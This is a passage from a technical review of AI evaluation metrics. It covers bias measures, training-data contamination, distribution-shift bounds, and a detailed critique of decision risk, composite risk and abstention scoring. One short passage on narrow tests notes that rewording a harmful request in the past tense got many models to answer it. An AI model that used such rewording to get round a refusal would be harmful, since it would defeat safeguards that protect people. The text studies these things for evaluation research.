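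The measurements often didn't match the stated worry, either. Thirty of the papers cited unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a motivation, but only four had a technique for measuring or reducing it. Another 23 gave a vague motivation or none.

The practice seems to have changed little. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years and found that 155 did not define bias. The gap is smaller for anyone who wants a formal taxonomy, because 94 of the 155 treated bias purely mathematically, and a formula is a sort of definition. The other 61 gave examples instead.

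The 94 do not explain why the quantity is harmful, or to whom. One paper in the review defines gender bias in image search as the normalised difference between the numbers of men and women in the results. This definition is exact, but it assigns the maximum possible bias to a fully correct set of results for "wives of Henry VIII", because they are all women.

The choice between formulas wouldn't matter much if they gave similar results. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tested this by applying two families of metric to the same list of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, taken from a survey of the community. For the first family, they took pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named and counted how often the model gave the stereotyped version a higher probability. A score of 50% is ideal. For the second, they gave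 the model a premise such as "Sarah is pansexual" and checked whether it concluded that "Sarah lacks moral fiber". The correct answer is always that the conclusion doesn't follow.

Scores from the two families were only weakly correlated. Across six models, each in three versions, the highest R² between them was 0.328, so one score accounted for at most a third of the variation in the other. Sometimes the scores moved in opposite directions. When researchers trained one model further on news about the community to reduce its bias, its score on the first metric improved from 70.7 to 58.5, but its score on the second worsened from 63.2 to 79.5.

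Some of this is probably noise. Most of the second family's metrics also correlated poorly with one another, and the models were small and old, with at most 1.6 billion parameters. But later studies found similar results with newer models. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares standard tests of gender bias with bias in bedtime stories, user personas and English exercises written by seven instruction-tuned models. The model that looked least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Nepali stereotypes, found that a model's agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted whether it would complete sentences in line with that stereotype.

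*Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes the conflict between earlier studies to researchers' use of different metrics for a model's internal associations and for its behaviour, and it introduces unified metrics. These might remove the conflict, but they wouldn't determine which behaviour to call bias. A taxonomy with a single entry for "bias" would therefore still combine quantities that can move in opposite directions.

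### What is outside the training data

Given a loss, one can estimate the out-of-distribution loss, R(f; Q), for free text as for any other output. It is harder to show that the distribution Q is new to the model, because developers rarely publish their training data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) could not establish whether the models it tested had already seen the supposedly new test sets.

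Publishing the training data helps less than one might expect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all the data from the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open model, and 1% of the rest. They were looking for "semantic duplicates", items worded differently from a test question that would still teach a model to solve it. They found duplicates for every question in one programming benchmark and for 76% of those in another. No standard method for removing test questions from training data caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

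Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on duplicates of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points, and by as much on the half whose duplicates the models had not seen. So a question can have no duplicate in the training data and still benefit from its neighbours' duplicates. "Outside the training data" is then a matter of degree, and where to draw the line depends on what one counts as a duplicate. (They used a language model to decide this, so the judge problem comes up here too.)

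Some detection methods work without access to the training data. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, put examples from a dataset into the prompt and measure how the model's confidence on the rest changes. The examples usually raise confidence if the dataset is new to the model, and may lower it if the model has memorised the dataset. They report that this clearly separates seen from unseen datasets. The method is a good test for memorisation, but a model can learn from a paraphrase without memorising the original.

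Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, avoid the problem by measuring how far users' prompts differ from those in the last stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions, rather than from the earlier web data. The users' prompts come from a public log of a million queries to OpenAI's models.

For each comparison, they trained one copy of a small model on prompts from one source, such as Tokyo, and another copy on prompts from the source of the test questions, such as California. Both copies answered the same 100 questions, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. They did this for 192 combinations of training and test prompts, with 81 models trained on the shifted data. They also measured how similar the two sets of prompts were on a scale from 0 to 1. Random samples from the whole log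 scored 0.96.

| Test prompts come from | Similarity to training prompts | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| A different group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| A different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The abstract calls this a "73% average loss". The figure is the average of the three loss rates, so it measures how often GPT-4o preferred the other copy's answer, not how much quality fell.

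The similarity score also doesn't explain the differences between the rows. Prompts from other user groups were slightly more similar to the training prompts than those from later months, yet the shifted model lost twice as often on them. This may be partly because, in the comparisons over time, the rival copy's training data came from the earlier months as well as the later ones, so the two copies had learned from similar material. Seegmiller and Preum's measure of shift is well defined, but it covers only one stage of training, so a prompt from Tokyo could count as new even if the model had already seen plenty of similar text from the web.

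### Shift that the text doesn't show

Another approach accepts that some of the shift can't be observed and puts a limit on the damage. Suppose a tester has questions with known answers from one hospital, but only questions from a second. A standard correction gives more weight to the first hospital's questions that resemble the second's. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) show in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that this correction misses two kinds of difference. The questions may leave out a difference, as when the second hospital's patients are older but the nurses never mention age. Or the difference may be in the text but be lost when a program turns the text into numbers.

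Their bound is

worst-case expected loss = adjusted estimate + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

The tester can estimate σ and ν from her data. σ is large if the visible features predict the loss badly, and ν is large if the correction has to weight some questions very heavily. The other three terms describe the missing information: how much it would improve the prediction of the loss (C_Y), how much it would change the weights (C_D), and how strongly those two effects are correlated (ρ).

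Suppose the adjusted error is 10%, σ = 0.3 and ν = 1.2. If ρ × C_Y × C_D is 0.1, the worst case is 13.6%, and if it is 0.5, the worst case is 28%. The tester can't tell from the data which is right, because ρ, C_Y and C_D depend on variables the tester never observed.

Lin and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4.1 with competition mathematics problems and altered versions of them. The standard correction made the model look better on the altered problems than it was. The omitted variables were much stronger when the alteration changed the logic of a problem than when it changed only surface details, as one would hope. They could work this out because they had the answers to the altered problems. A tester without answers has to guess how strong the omitted variables are, and they suggest hiding some known features to see how much difference that makes. This is sensible, but it assumes the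 unknown features matter about as much as the known ones. The tester is in effect choosing an uncertainty set, and she may choose a poor one.

### The case for narrow tests

One response is to test only where the terms have clear values. Both position papers on attacks recommend more such tests. Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. They also propose training a model to hide a key unless it receives a secret input, so that testers know in advance that a successful attack exists.

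The same can be done for the other terms. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typos, then added typos to its input. Those typos were therefore almost certainly outside its training data. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a set of 41 harmful behaviours on which judges do better, averaging 70% accuracy.

Tests like these are good for comparing methods, since a difference in results is less likely to come from the judge or a vague definition. But they cover fewer cases. A result about typos in children's stories may not carry over to a new hospital, and the 41 behaviours were chosen to be easy to judge. For bias, *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turned a multiple-choice test into story prompts and got results inconsistent with those of the original test.

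Schwinn and colleagues admit this is a serious objection. Image classifiers that resisted small changes to pixels still failed when the colours or weather in the image changed. Many leading language models refused a harmful request in the present tense but answered it when it was reworded in the past tense. People found this weakness, which automated attacks had missed.

Rando and colleagues would therefore keep both sorts of research, as long as researchers state which they are doing. Well-defined problems are better for learning why attacks work and whether defences improve. But if someone gets a model to write working instructions for a poison, the developer has a reason to act, even though nobody can define "harmful" or calculate a rate.

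## Decision risk and composite risk

Shen and Kejriwal defined decision risk and composite risk for multiple-choice tests, a narrow setting in which the tester knows the right option and can remove it to create a question with no right answer. The definitions are therefore exact enough to check with arithmetic.

### Whether to answer and what to answer

Shen and Kejriwal describe a system that applies two rules in order. The decision rule determines whether the system answers (dr = 1) or abstains (dr = 0). If it answers, the selection rule picks one of the options. They assume the usual selection rule, which picks the option with the highest confidence score. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant to choose among four doses, and the model gives them confidence scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the system answers, it picks the first dose.

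Decision risk depends on whether the question has a correct answer among the options. Its value for a question is 1, and otherwise 0, if either

- the question has a correct answer but the system abstains, or
- the question has no correct answer but the system answers.

Composite risk applies only to questions with exactly one correct answer. Its value is 1, and otherwise 0, if either

- the system answers and the option it selects is wrong, or
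- the system abstains but the option it would have selected is right.

A decision risk occurs when dr doesn't match whether a correct answer exists, and a composite risk occurs when dr doesn't match whether the model's own choice is correct. Both are loss functions, so averaging either one over a set of questions gives an expected loss like those in the earlier sections.

To measure composite risk, a tester has to know what the system would have answered when it abstained. The tester can find this out in this setting because the model scores the options whether or not the system answers. If a chatbot only writes "I don't know", the tester has no answer to check.

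### Six possible outcomes

The two definitions together distinguish six outcomes. The table applies them to an invented test of 1,000 questions, 800 answerable and 200 unanswerable.

| Outcome | Questions | Decision risk | Composite risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer given | 540 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer given | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Right answer withheld | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer withheld | 120 | 1 | 0 |
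| Unanswerable question answered | 50 | 1 | does not apply |
| Abstention on unanswerable question | 150 | 0 | does not apply |

The average decision risk is (80 + 120 + 50) / 1,000 = 25%. The average composite risk, which excludes the unanswerable questions, is (60 + 80) / 800 = 17.5%.

The two types overlap because a withheld right answer is an error under both definitions. An analyst who added 250 decision errors to 140 composite errors would get 390, although the system made errors of either type on only 310 questions.

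A bigger problem is that the definitions conflict. Suppose the right dose is 5 milligrams, the model's top choice is 50, and the system abstains. That is a decision risk, since the right dose was on the list, but it isn't a composite risk, since the system held back a wrong answer. If the system had recommended 50 milligrams instead, that would have been a composite risk but not a decision risk. So on an answerable question that the model would get wrong, the system commits one error or the other whatever it does. In general,

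decision errors + composite errors = W + 2 × (right answers withheld) + (unanswerable questions answered),

where W is the number of answerable questions on which the model's choice is wrong. In the example this is 180 + 160 + 50 = 390. A better decision rule could bring the last two terms down to zero, but it can't change W. With a perfect detector of unanswerable questions, the system would have no decision risk and a composite risk of 180/800 = 22.5%. If it instead abstained exactly when it would otherwise have been wrong or the question had no answer, composite risk would be zero and decision risk 18%.

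Shen and Kejriwal partly avoid this conflict by assuming that, for decision risk, the selection rule is "fixed and optimal". A model that always selects the right answer never produces the two outcomes in dispute. But the only composite risk possible for such a model is withholding a right answer, which is already a decision risk, so composite risk would add nothing as a separate category.

The conflict also appears in a 2024 case study by Shen and Kejriwal. They expanded questions to 5, 10 or 15 options, always including the right one, and wrote that an ideal decision rule would answer every question. With more options, the models generally made more mistakes and the decision rule abstained more often. All of these abstentions were errors under the definition of decision risk. Yet on two of the expanded tests, Shen and Kejriwal credit some versions of the rule with withholding 68% of the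 answers that would probably have been wrong. They rightly see this as an achievement, but it counts as one only under composite risk.

### Older measures of the same errors

Composite risk penalizes a system for withholding right answers, which the usual measures for systems that can abstain do not. Selective risk is the error rate among the questions a system answers, and for the answerable questions in the example it is 60/600 = 10%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) instead recommends comparing methods by what it calls generalized risk. This is the formula E[ℓ(ŷ′, y) × dr] again, with no penalty for abstaining, and it comes to 60/800 = 7.5%. Composite risk adds the right answers withheld, which brings the total to 7.5% + 10% = 17.5%. For a system that always abstained, it would be 77.5%.

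But this quantity is older than Shen and Kejriwal's work. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) uses a measure called classification quality, the share of cases that a classifier either gets right and keeps or gets wrong and rejects. In the example it is (540 + 120) / 800 = 82.5%, which is 1 minus the composite risk. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) explains why accuracy on the accepted cases isn't enough. A classifier that rejects all its mistakes has perfect accuracy on what remains, even if it also rejects many correct answers. So a loss that counts both accepted mistakes and rejected correct answers, which seemed to be missing from the earlier fields, already existed for classifiers.

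The 2015 measure also suggests a simple test of a decision rule. If a system answers everything, its composite risk is the model's error rate, 22.5% in the example. If both errors matter equally, a rule that lowers this to 17.5% is useful, and one that raises it is worse than no rule.

Research on abstention uses measures closely related to decision risk. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, sorts results into five outcomes, and *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar table. Both put every abstention on an answerable question into one cell. The survey's score for excessive caution would therefore be 200/800 = 25% in the example, although 120 of those 200 abstentions prevented a wrong answer. Shen and Kejriwal's two rules are probably most useful because they make it possible to split that cell.

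### The experiments

Shen and Kejriwal tested their definitions on four multiple-choice benchmarks of common sense. In aNLI, a model reads two observations and chooses the better explanation. In one example, Erin tried to learn to draw and later joined a drawing class, and the model chooses between her having practised at home without success and her having become known for her talent. HellaSwag and SocialIQA test common sense about everyday and social situations, and PIQA tests it about physical tasks. One PIQA question is whether to take a steak out of cold storage or warm storage before seasoning it.

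They used two models that are now old. They trained RoBERTa Ensemble, which outputs a score for each option, separately for each benchmark. They prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, to produce similar scores.

Since every question in these benchmarks has a right answer, they had to make unanswerable ones. They call this "risk injection", and in 2023 they did it in three ways:

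- Blank prompt: delete the question and keep the options.
- Wrong question: keep the options and swap in a question from another item.
- No right answer: keep the question and replace the correct option with one from another item.

These alterations come from an earlier study with a different aim. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2022) tested whether a model still preferred some options when it had no reason to. Given a blank prompt, an unbiased model would choose at random.

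Shen and Kejriwal report in 2024 that GPT-3.5's built-in decision rule answered 88.7% of the altered questions. Its decision accuracy, which is 1 minus the average decision risk, was 55.7% on a test where half the questions were altered, which implies that it answered nearly all of the unaltered ones too. Madhusudhan and colleagues found something similar with a test on Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, where half the questions had no right option except "I don't know / none of the above". GPT-3.5 Turbo chose that option for 0.6% of those questions, or 10.2% with an instruction that encouraged abstention. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 32.8% and 50.8%.

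The 55.7% depends heavily on the mix of questions. If a system answers every answerable question and 88.7% of the unanswerable ones, its decision risk is 0.887 times the share of unanswerable questions. The risk is about 44% when unanswerable questions make up half the test, but less than 1% when they make up one in a hundred. A hospital would need to know how often nurses ask unanswerable questions before it could use such a number.

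Shen and Kejriwal's remedy is an external decision rule called DwD ("Deciding when to Decide"). They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on equal numbers of original and altered questions. In 2023, its inputs were the prompt's length in characters, the predicted answer's length, the spread of the model's confidence scores, the similarity in meaning between the prompt and each option (estimated by a separate program), and the spread of those similarities.

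They compared DwD with three simpler rules. One flips a coin. Another abstains when the model's confidence scores are too close together, because then no option stands out. The last is a "calibrator", also a random forest, whose inputs are the prompt length, the answer length and the confidence scores.

Each cell of the table gives DwD's lowest and highest decision accuracy with RoBERTa across the four benchmarks. Half the questions in each test were altered, so a rule that always answered would score 0.50, and deciding by coin flip would average the same.

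| Alteration in training | Accuracy on the same alteration | Accuracy on the other alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| Wrong question | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.62 to 0.77 |
| No right answer | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.63 to 0.90 |

DwD usually did much better than the simpler rules. On wrong questions, for example, the calibrator scored 0.56 to 0.73 and the confidence threshold 0.55 to 0.64 when they were also trained on that alteration. The threshold's weakness fits a later finding in *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) that removing the right answer barely lowered video question-answering models' confidence in the option they chose.

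It is unclear what the 2024 scores in the last column measure. In 2023, each score was an average over the two alterations that DwD had not trained on. Shen and Kejriwal dropped blank prompts from the 2024 paper, which left only one such alteration, but the scores are identical to those from 2023.

### What DwD learned

The version of DwD trained on blank prompts was almost perfect on blank prompts and no better than chance on anything else. It probably relied on prompt length, since abstaining whenever the length is zero is a perfect rule for this alteration. The other alterations never leave the prompt blank, so following this rule means always answering, which scores 0.50.

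The simpler rules support this explanation. The calibrator, which also receives the prompt length, scored 0.95 to 1.00 on blank prompts and 0.50 on the rest. The confidence threshold, which doesn't receive the prompt length, scored only 0.53 to 0.71 on blank prompts. Shen and Kejriwal describe the result as overfitting and leave this version out of their tests of composite risk.

The other versions of DwD may have learned something similar but less obvious. Swapping questions between items leaves options that have nothing to do with the prompt. In one of the 2022 examples, the question is about Tom and both options are about Kat. Replacing the right option with one from another item usually makes it the only option that is off topic. DwD's similarity inputs are well suited to detecting both changes. The calibrator has no such inputs and did much worse, which is consistent with this explanation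 but doesn't prove it. In 2024 Shen and Kejriwal themselves warned that training on artificial examples might lead DwD to detect ambiguity rather than whether the model can answer.

This matters because many real unanswerable questions are on topic. If someone leaves the right dose off a list, the remaining options are still doses. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) shows that such questions can be much harder for models. Given random wrong options plus "none of the above", models chose "none of the above" in 93–100% of cases. With the question's original wrong options, the rate fell to 79–88% on one dataset and 7–37% on ECtHR, which draws on European Court of Human Rights cases.

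Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, made a harder version of the "no right answer" alteration. They deleted the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions without replacing it, so all the remaining options were on topic. The prompt told models to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%. On a smaller test covering many subjects, GPT-5-mini's rate was 46.5%, compared with 14.4% on the mathematics questions, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

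A model might choose a wrong option because it couldn't answer the original question, or because it could but failed to detect that the correct option was missing. To separate these explanations, Kim and Jung looked only at questions that a model had got right every time before the correct option was deleted. The rates fell only slightly, to 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Prompt wording made more difference. GPT-5-mini's rate on such questions rose from 12.8% to 23.5% when the prompt mentioned the penalty for wrong answers but not the possibility that every option was wrong.

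These results cover only half of decision risk, because Kim and Jung didn't test how often models abstain when the right option is present. A model that always abstained would score perfectly on their altered questions.

Detectors trained on more natural examples can also learn shortcuts. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, examined two standard sets of unanswerable questions, such as whether mathematics was invented or discovered. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated these from the answerable questions with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This worked because the answerable questions came from trivia datasets and had a different style.

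Word frequencies did not help tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones when the two versions were almost identical. Classifiers that used the models' internal activity still worked, including on other datasets where the same kind of information was missing, so some detectors learn more than a shortcut. But *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) notes that several promising methods often fail on new datasets, and DwD's results on a few artificial alterations can't show that it would do better.

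### A ratio that favours a coin flip

For composite risk, Shen and Kejriwal report sensitivity, the share of the model's right choices that the system gives, and specificity, the share of its wrong choices that the system withholds. In the example of 1,000 questions, sensitivity is 540/620 = 87.1% and specificity is 120/180 = 66.7%. Composite risk combines the two. If a is the model's accuracy on answerable questions, then

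composite risk = a × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity).

Sensitivity and specificity are good measures as long as they are read together. They add up to 1 for any rule whose decisions don't depend on whether the model is right. For example, a rule that picks a random 90% of questions to answer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.10. With RoBERTa, the version of DwD trained on wrong questions had sensitivities of 0.78 to 0.96 and specificities of 0.53 to 0.68. The sums ranged from 1.31 to 1.64, so it did distinguish right choices from wrong ones.

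With GPT-3.5, sensitivity and specificity summed to between 0.90 and 1.03 for both versions of DwD, which is about what chance would give. These results don't support Shen and Kejriwal's claim that DwD, which they had trained only on RoBERTa's scores, generalised to GPT-3.5 to a reasonable degree.

The claim rests on another measure, which they call the relative risk ratio:

published ratio = P(model's choice is wrong, given that the system answers) / P(model's choice is right, given that it abstains).

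In the example, this ratio is (60/600) / (80/200) = 0.25. Shen and Kejriwal say that a ratio significantly below 1 means the decision rule significantly reduces composite risk.

Relative risk is normally the probability of an event in one group divided by the probability of the same event in another, as defined in StatPearls (2026), a medical reference work that the paper cites in an earlier edition. If 17% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer, the relative risk is 17. A value of 1 means there is no difference between the groups. The published ratio instead has a wrong choice in the numerator and a right choice in the denominator, so a value of 1 doesn't have that meaning.

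A coin flip makes the problem clear. It ignores the model, so on average the model's choices are as accurate on the questions the system answers as on those it withholds. The chance of a wrong choice is 1 − a among the former, and the chance of a right one is a among the latter. Then

published ratio for a coin flip = (1 − a) / a.

This is below 1 for any model that is right more than half the time. For a model with 80% accuracy it is 0.25.

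This happened in Shen and Kejriwal's 2023 results. Their rules included a coin flip, and its ratios with RoBERTa were almost as low as DwD's. The table also includes an estimate of DwD's ordinary relative risk, the model's error rate on the questions the system answers divided by its error rate on those it withholds. The estimate uses DwD's published sensitivity and specificity and takes RoBERTa's accuracy from the coin's ratio.

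| Benchmark | Coin flip, published ratio | DwD, published ratio | DwD, ordinary relative risk (coin flip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 0.241 | 0.237 | about 0.15 |
| HellaSwag | 0.212 | 0.182 | about 0.08 |
| PIQA | 0.322 | 0.308 | about 0.26 |
| SocialIQA | 0.289 | 0.257 | about 0.36 |

The coin's ratios imply that RoBERTa was right on 76% to 83% of questions. This is plausible, since *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (2020) reports that a RoBERTa Ensemble averaged more than 80% on five benchmarks of this type.

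In 2023 Shen and Kejriwal wrote that all the rules, including the coin flip, significantly reduced composite risk. They also took DwD's average ratio of 0.246 to mean that answering was about a quarter as risky as abstaining. The coin flip's average was 0.266. The 2024 paper repeats the 0.246 but leaves the coin flip out of its table of ratios, so readers can't compare the two.

The ratio can also be low for a harmful rule. On PIQA, one version of the confidence threshold released only 48.5% of the model's right choices but 81% of its wrong ones. The released answers were more than three times as likely to be wrong as the withheld ones. The published ratio for this version was 0.348, which counts as a significant reduction in risk by Shen and Kejriwal's criterion.

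Worse, the ratio can rise when a rule improves. Suppose the system in the example now gives 60 of the 80 right answers it had withheld, and nothing else changes. Its composite risk falls from 17.5% to 10%. But the published ratio goes up from 0.25 to

(60/660) / (20/140) = 0.64,

because right choices are now a much smaller share of what it withholds. The ordinary relative risk improves from 0.17 to 0.11. Traub and colleagues require that a measure for comparing selective systems improve whenever the system gets better in one respect and no worse in the other. They wrote this requirement for a different group of measures, but it is a reasonable minimum for any score, and the published ratio doesn't meet it.

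So the ratio understates DwD's performance as well. With RoBERTa, DwD did much better than a coin flip on all four benchmarks (last column of the table), but this is barely visible in the published ratios.

A system that answers everything is a harder baseline to beat. By the same kind of estimate, DwD's composite risk was lower than this baseline's on aNLI (about 14% versus 19%) and HellaSwag (9% versus 17%), and nearly equal on PIQA (23% versus 24%). On SocialIQA it was higher (about 28% versus 22%) because DwD withheld more right answers than wrong ones. The accuracy figures are rough, but given DwD's sensitivity and specificity on SocialIQA, it could beat answering everything there only if RoBERTa's accuracy were below about 71%.

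Shen and Kejriwal point out that DwD's ratio on PIQA was lower for GPT-3.5 (0.227) than for RoBERTa (0.308). But a coin flip would get 0.227 with any model that is right 81% of the time. The GPT-3.5 figures are also somewhat inconsistent. On aNLI, the results for one version of DwD imply that the model was right on about 68% of questions, and those for the other version imply about 80%.

### What the two definitions leave out

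The definitions are better than the experiments. They depend on three variables: whether the question has a correct answer, whether the model's choice is correct, and whether the system answers. With these variables and a rate for each category, the definitions meet the first section's requirements for a formal taxonomy. However, the six outcomes don't overlap, so they are a better set of categories than the two types.

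A tester could combine these losses with the definitions from research on attacks, bias and distribution shift, for example by measuring composite risk separately for each social group, or decision risk when an attacker is trying to make the system answer. Shen and Kejriwal contributed two loss functions to a general formalism but didn't supply the formalism itself, and one of the two functions already existed under another name.

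The variables are also crude. The definitions treat a question as either having a correct answer or not, although Shen and Kejriwal give disagreement among experts as a reason for ambiguity. If two pharmacists disagree about whether a dose is acceptable, they will put the same abstention in different rows. Composite risk requires a single correct answer, so it doesn't apply when two of the doses are acceptable. The definitions also treat all unanswerable questions alike, regardless of why they have no answer.

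Outside multiple-choice tests, a system can do more than answer or abstain. An assistant might give a maximum safe dose and decline to be more specific, or ask for the patient's weight. *Know Your Limits* proposes scoring partial abstentions as a weighted sum, but someone has to choose the weights.

Asking a question is harder to score because its value depends on what happens next. Kamiński and colleagues built a system that asked the user for missing information whenever a detector judged that a conversation didn't yet contain enough. The system's success rate came within 0.08 of what it would have been with perfect detection. But the models didn't reliably do better with the system than without it, mostly because they made poor use of the user's replies. A developer could therefore lower a system's decision risk without making the system more useful.

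Finally, both definitions count every error as 1, although Shen and Kejriwal acknowledge that one kind of decision error may have worse consequences than the other in some applications. For the hospital, withholding a correct dose that a nurse could look up in a minute counts as much as recommending ten times the right amount.

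## When errors have different costs

If some errors cost more than others, types of risk might be unnecessary. A hospital could assign a cost to every outcome, multiply it by how often that outcome happens, add up the results, and buy the system with the lowest total. This would also settle what to do with an answerable question that the model would get wrong, where decision risk and composite risk conflict.

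### One total instead of two types

In the invented test of 1,000 questions, the model's choice is right on 620 and wrong on 180, and the other 200 have no right answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, including any answer to a question that has no right one, and withholding a right answer costs 1. The selective system gave 110 wrong answers and withheld 80 right ones, so its total cost is 110 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 1,180. A system that always answers would give 380 wrong answers, for a total of 3,800. If the two costs are swapped, the system that always answers is better, with a total of 380 against 910 for the selective system.

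Decision risk and composite risk fit into the same scheme. Each assigns a cost of either 0 or 1 to each of the six outcomes.

| Outcome | Questions | Decision risk | Composite risk | Wrong answers cost 10 | Withheld right answers cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer given | 540 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer given | 60 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Right answer withheld | 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
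| Wrong answer withheld | 120 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable question answered | 50 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Abstention on unanswerable question | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost | 1,000 | 250 | 140 | 1,180 | 910 |

(Composite risk doesn't apply to unanswerable questions, which has the same effect as a cost of 0, except that one then divides the total by 800.)

The two types are two of infinitely many possible columns. Neither is an obvious choice for a hospital, because each has a zero in a row where a patient could get a wrong dose.

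A hospital's choice of system implies a judgment about the costs of errors, even if the hospital never states one. Let w be the cost of a wrong answer and let a withheld right answer cost 1. The selective system then costs 110w + 80, always answering costs 380w, and always abstaining costs 620. The selective system is the cheapest only if w is between about 0.3 and 4.9, so a hospital that buys it in preference to the other two is acting as if w were in that range.

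### Chow's rule

So far the decision rule has been fixed, but when the costs are known, one can also work out when a system should answer. Chow solved this problem in 1970 for classifiers that may reject a case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents a version in which an error costs 1 and a rejection costs a smaller amount d. The classifier should then answer if its chance of being right is more than 1 − d, so if d is 0.2, it should answer when that chance is above 80%.

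The rule is easy to derive for a system that scores points. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c.

This is better than 0 exactly when

p > c / (1 + c).

This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, a wrong one loses 1 + c points and an abstention loses 1, so an abstention loses 1/(1 + c) as much as an error. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the confidence threshold, c/(1 + c).

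If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty is 10 times the reward, the threshold is 91%, and if it is 99 times the reward, the threshold is 99%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess.

The same threshold applies to the hospital, where a withheld right answer costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 10. Only 540 of the selective system's 650 answers, or 83%, were right, which is too low for those costs. The hospital would do better with a system that never answered, at a cost of 620. It would do better still with one that answered only when its chance of being right was above 91%, if any questions met that bar.

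A system doesn't need to know p exactly to follow the rule, as long as it knows which side of the threshold p is on. But getting the side wrong can greatly lower its score. Suppose a model is 95% confident on a set of questions and right on only 80% of them. With c = 10 it will answer them all, with an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 per answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if one knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and that using a separate threshold for each class can help.

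### Coverage and selective risk

A developer who sells to many hospitals can't know each one's c, but she can describe the choices open to them. Researchers usually do this with two numbers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, define them roughly as follows, where dr is again 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains:

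coverage = P(dr = 1),

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | dr = 1].

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Over all 1,000 questions in the example, it is 65%, and selective risk is 110/650, or about 17%.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) applied these ideas to question answering three years before Shen and Kejriwal's first paper. Their system answers if the model's confidence is at least some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually selective risk, and plotting risk against coverage gives a risk–coverage curve. They summarise the curve by the area under it and by the highest coverage the system can reach at a chosen level of risk.

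Chow's rule gives a point on this curve for each value of c. The area under the curve averages over every threshold, including many that would be unreasonable in practice, so one system can have a better area than another and still perform worse at the threshold a hospital needs.

### Scores that reward guessing

Accuracy, the most common score for language models, is the share of questions a model gets right. It corresponds to c = 0 because an abstention counts the same as an error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) imagine a Model A that always signals when it is unsure and never makes anything up. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Some of its guesses will be right, so Model B gets the higher accuracy.

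*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most popular benchmarks favour guessing. It reports that on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. The paper also tests a simple way to reduce false answers on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors for every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would have a reason not to use it.

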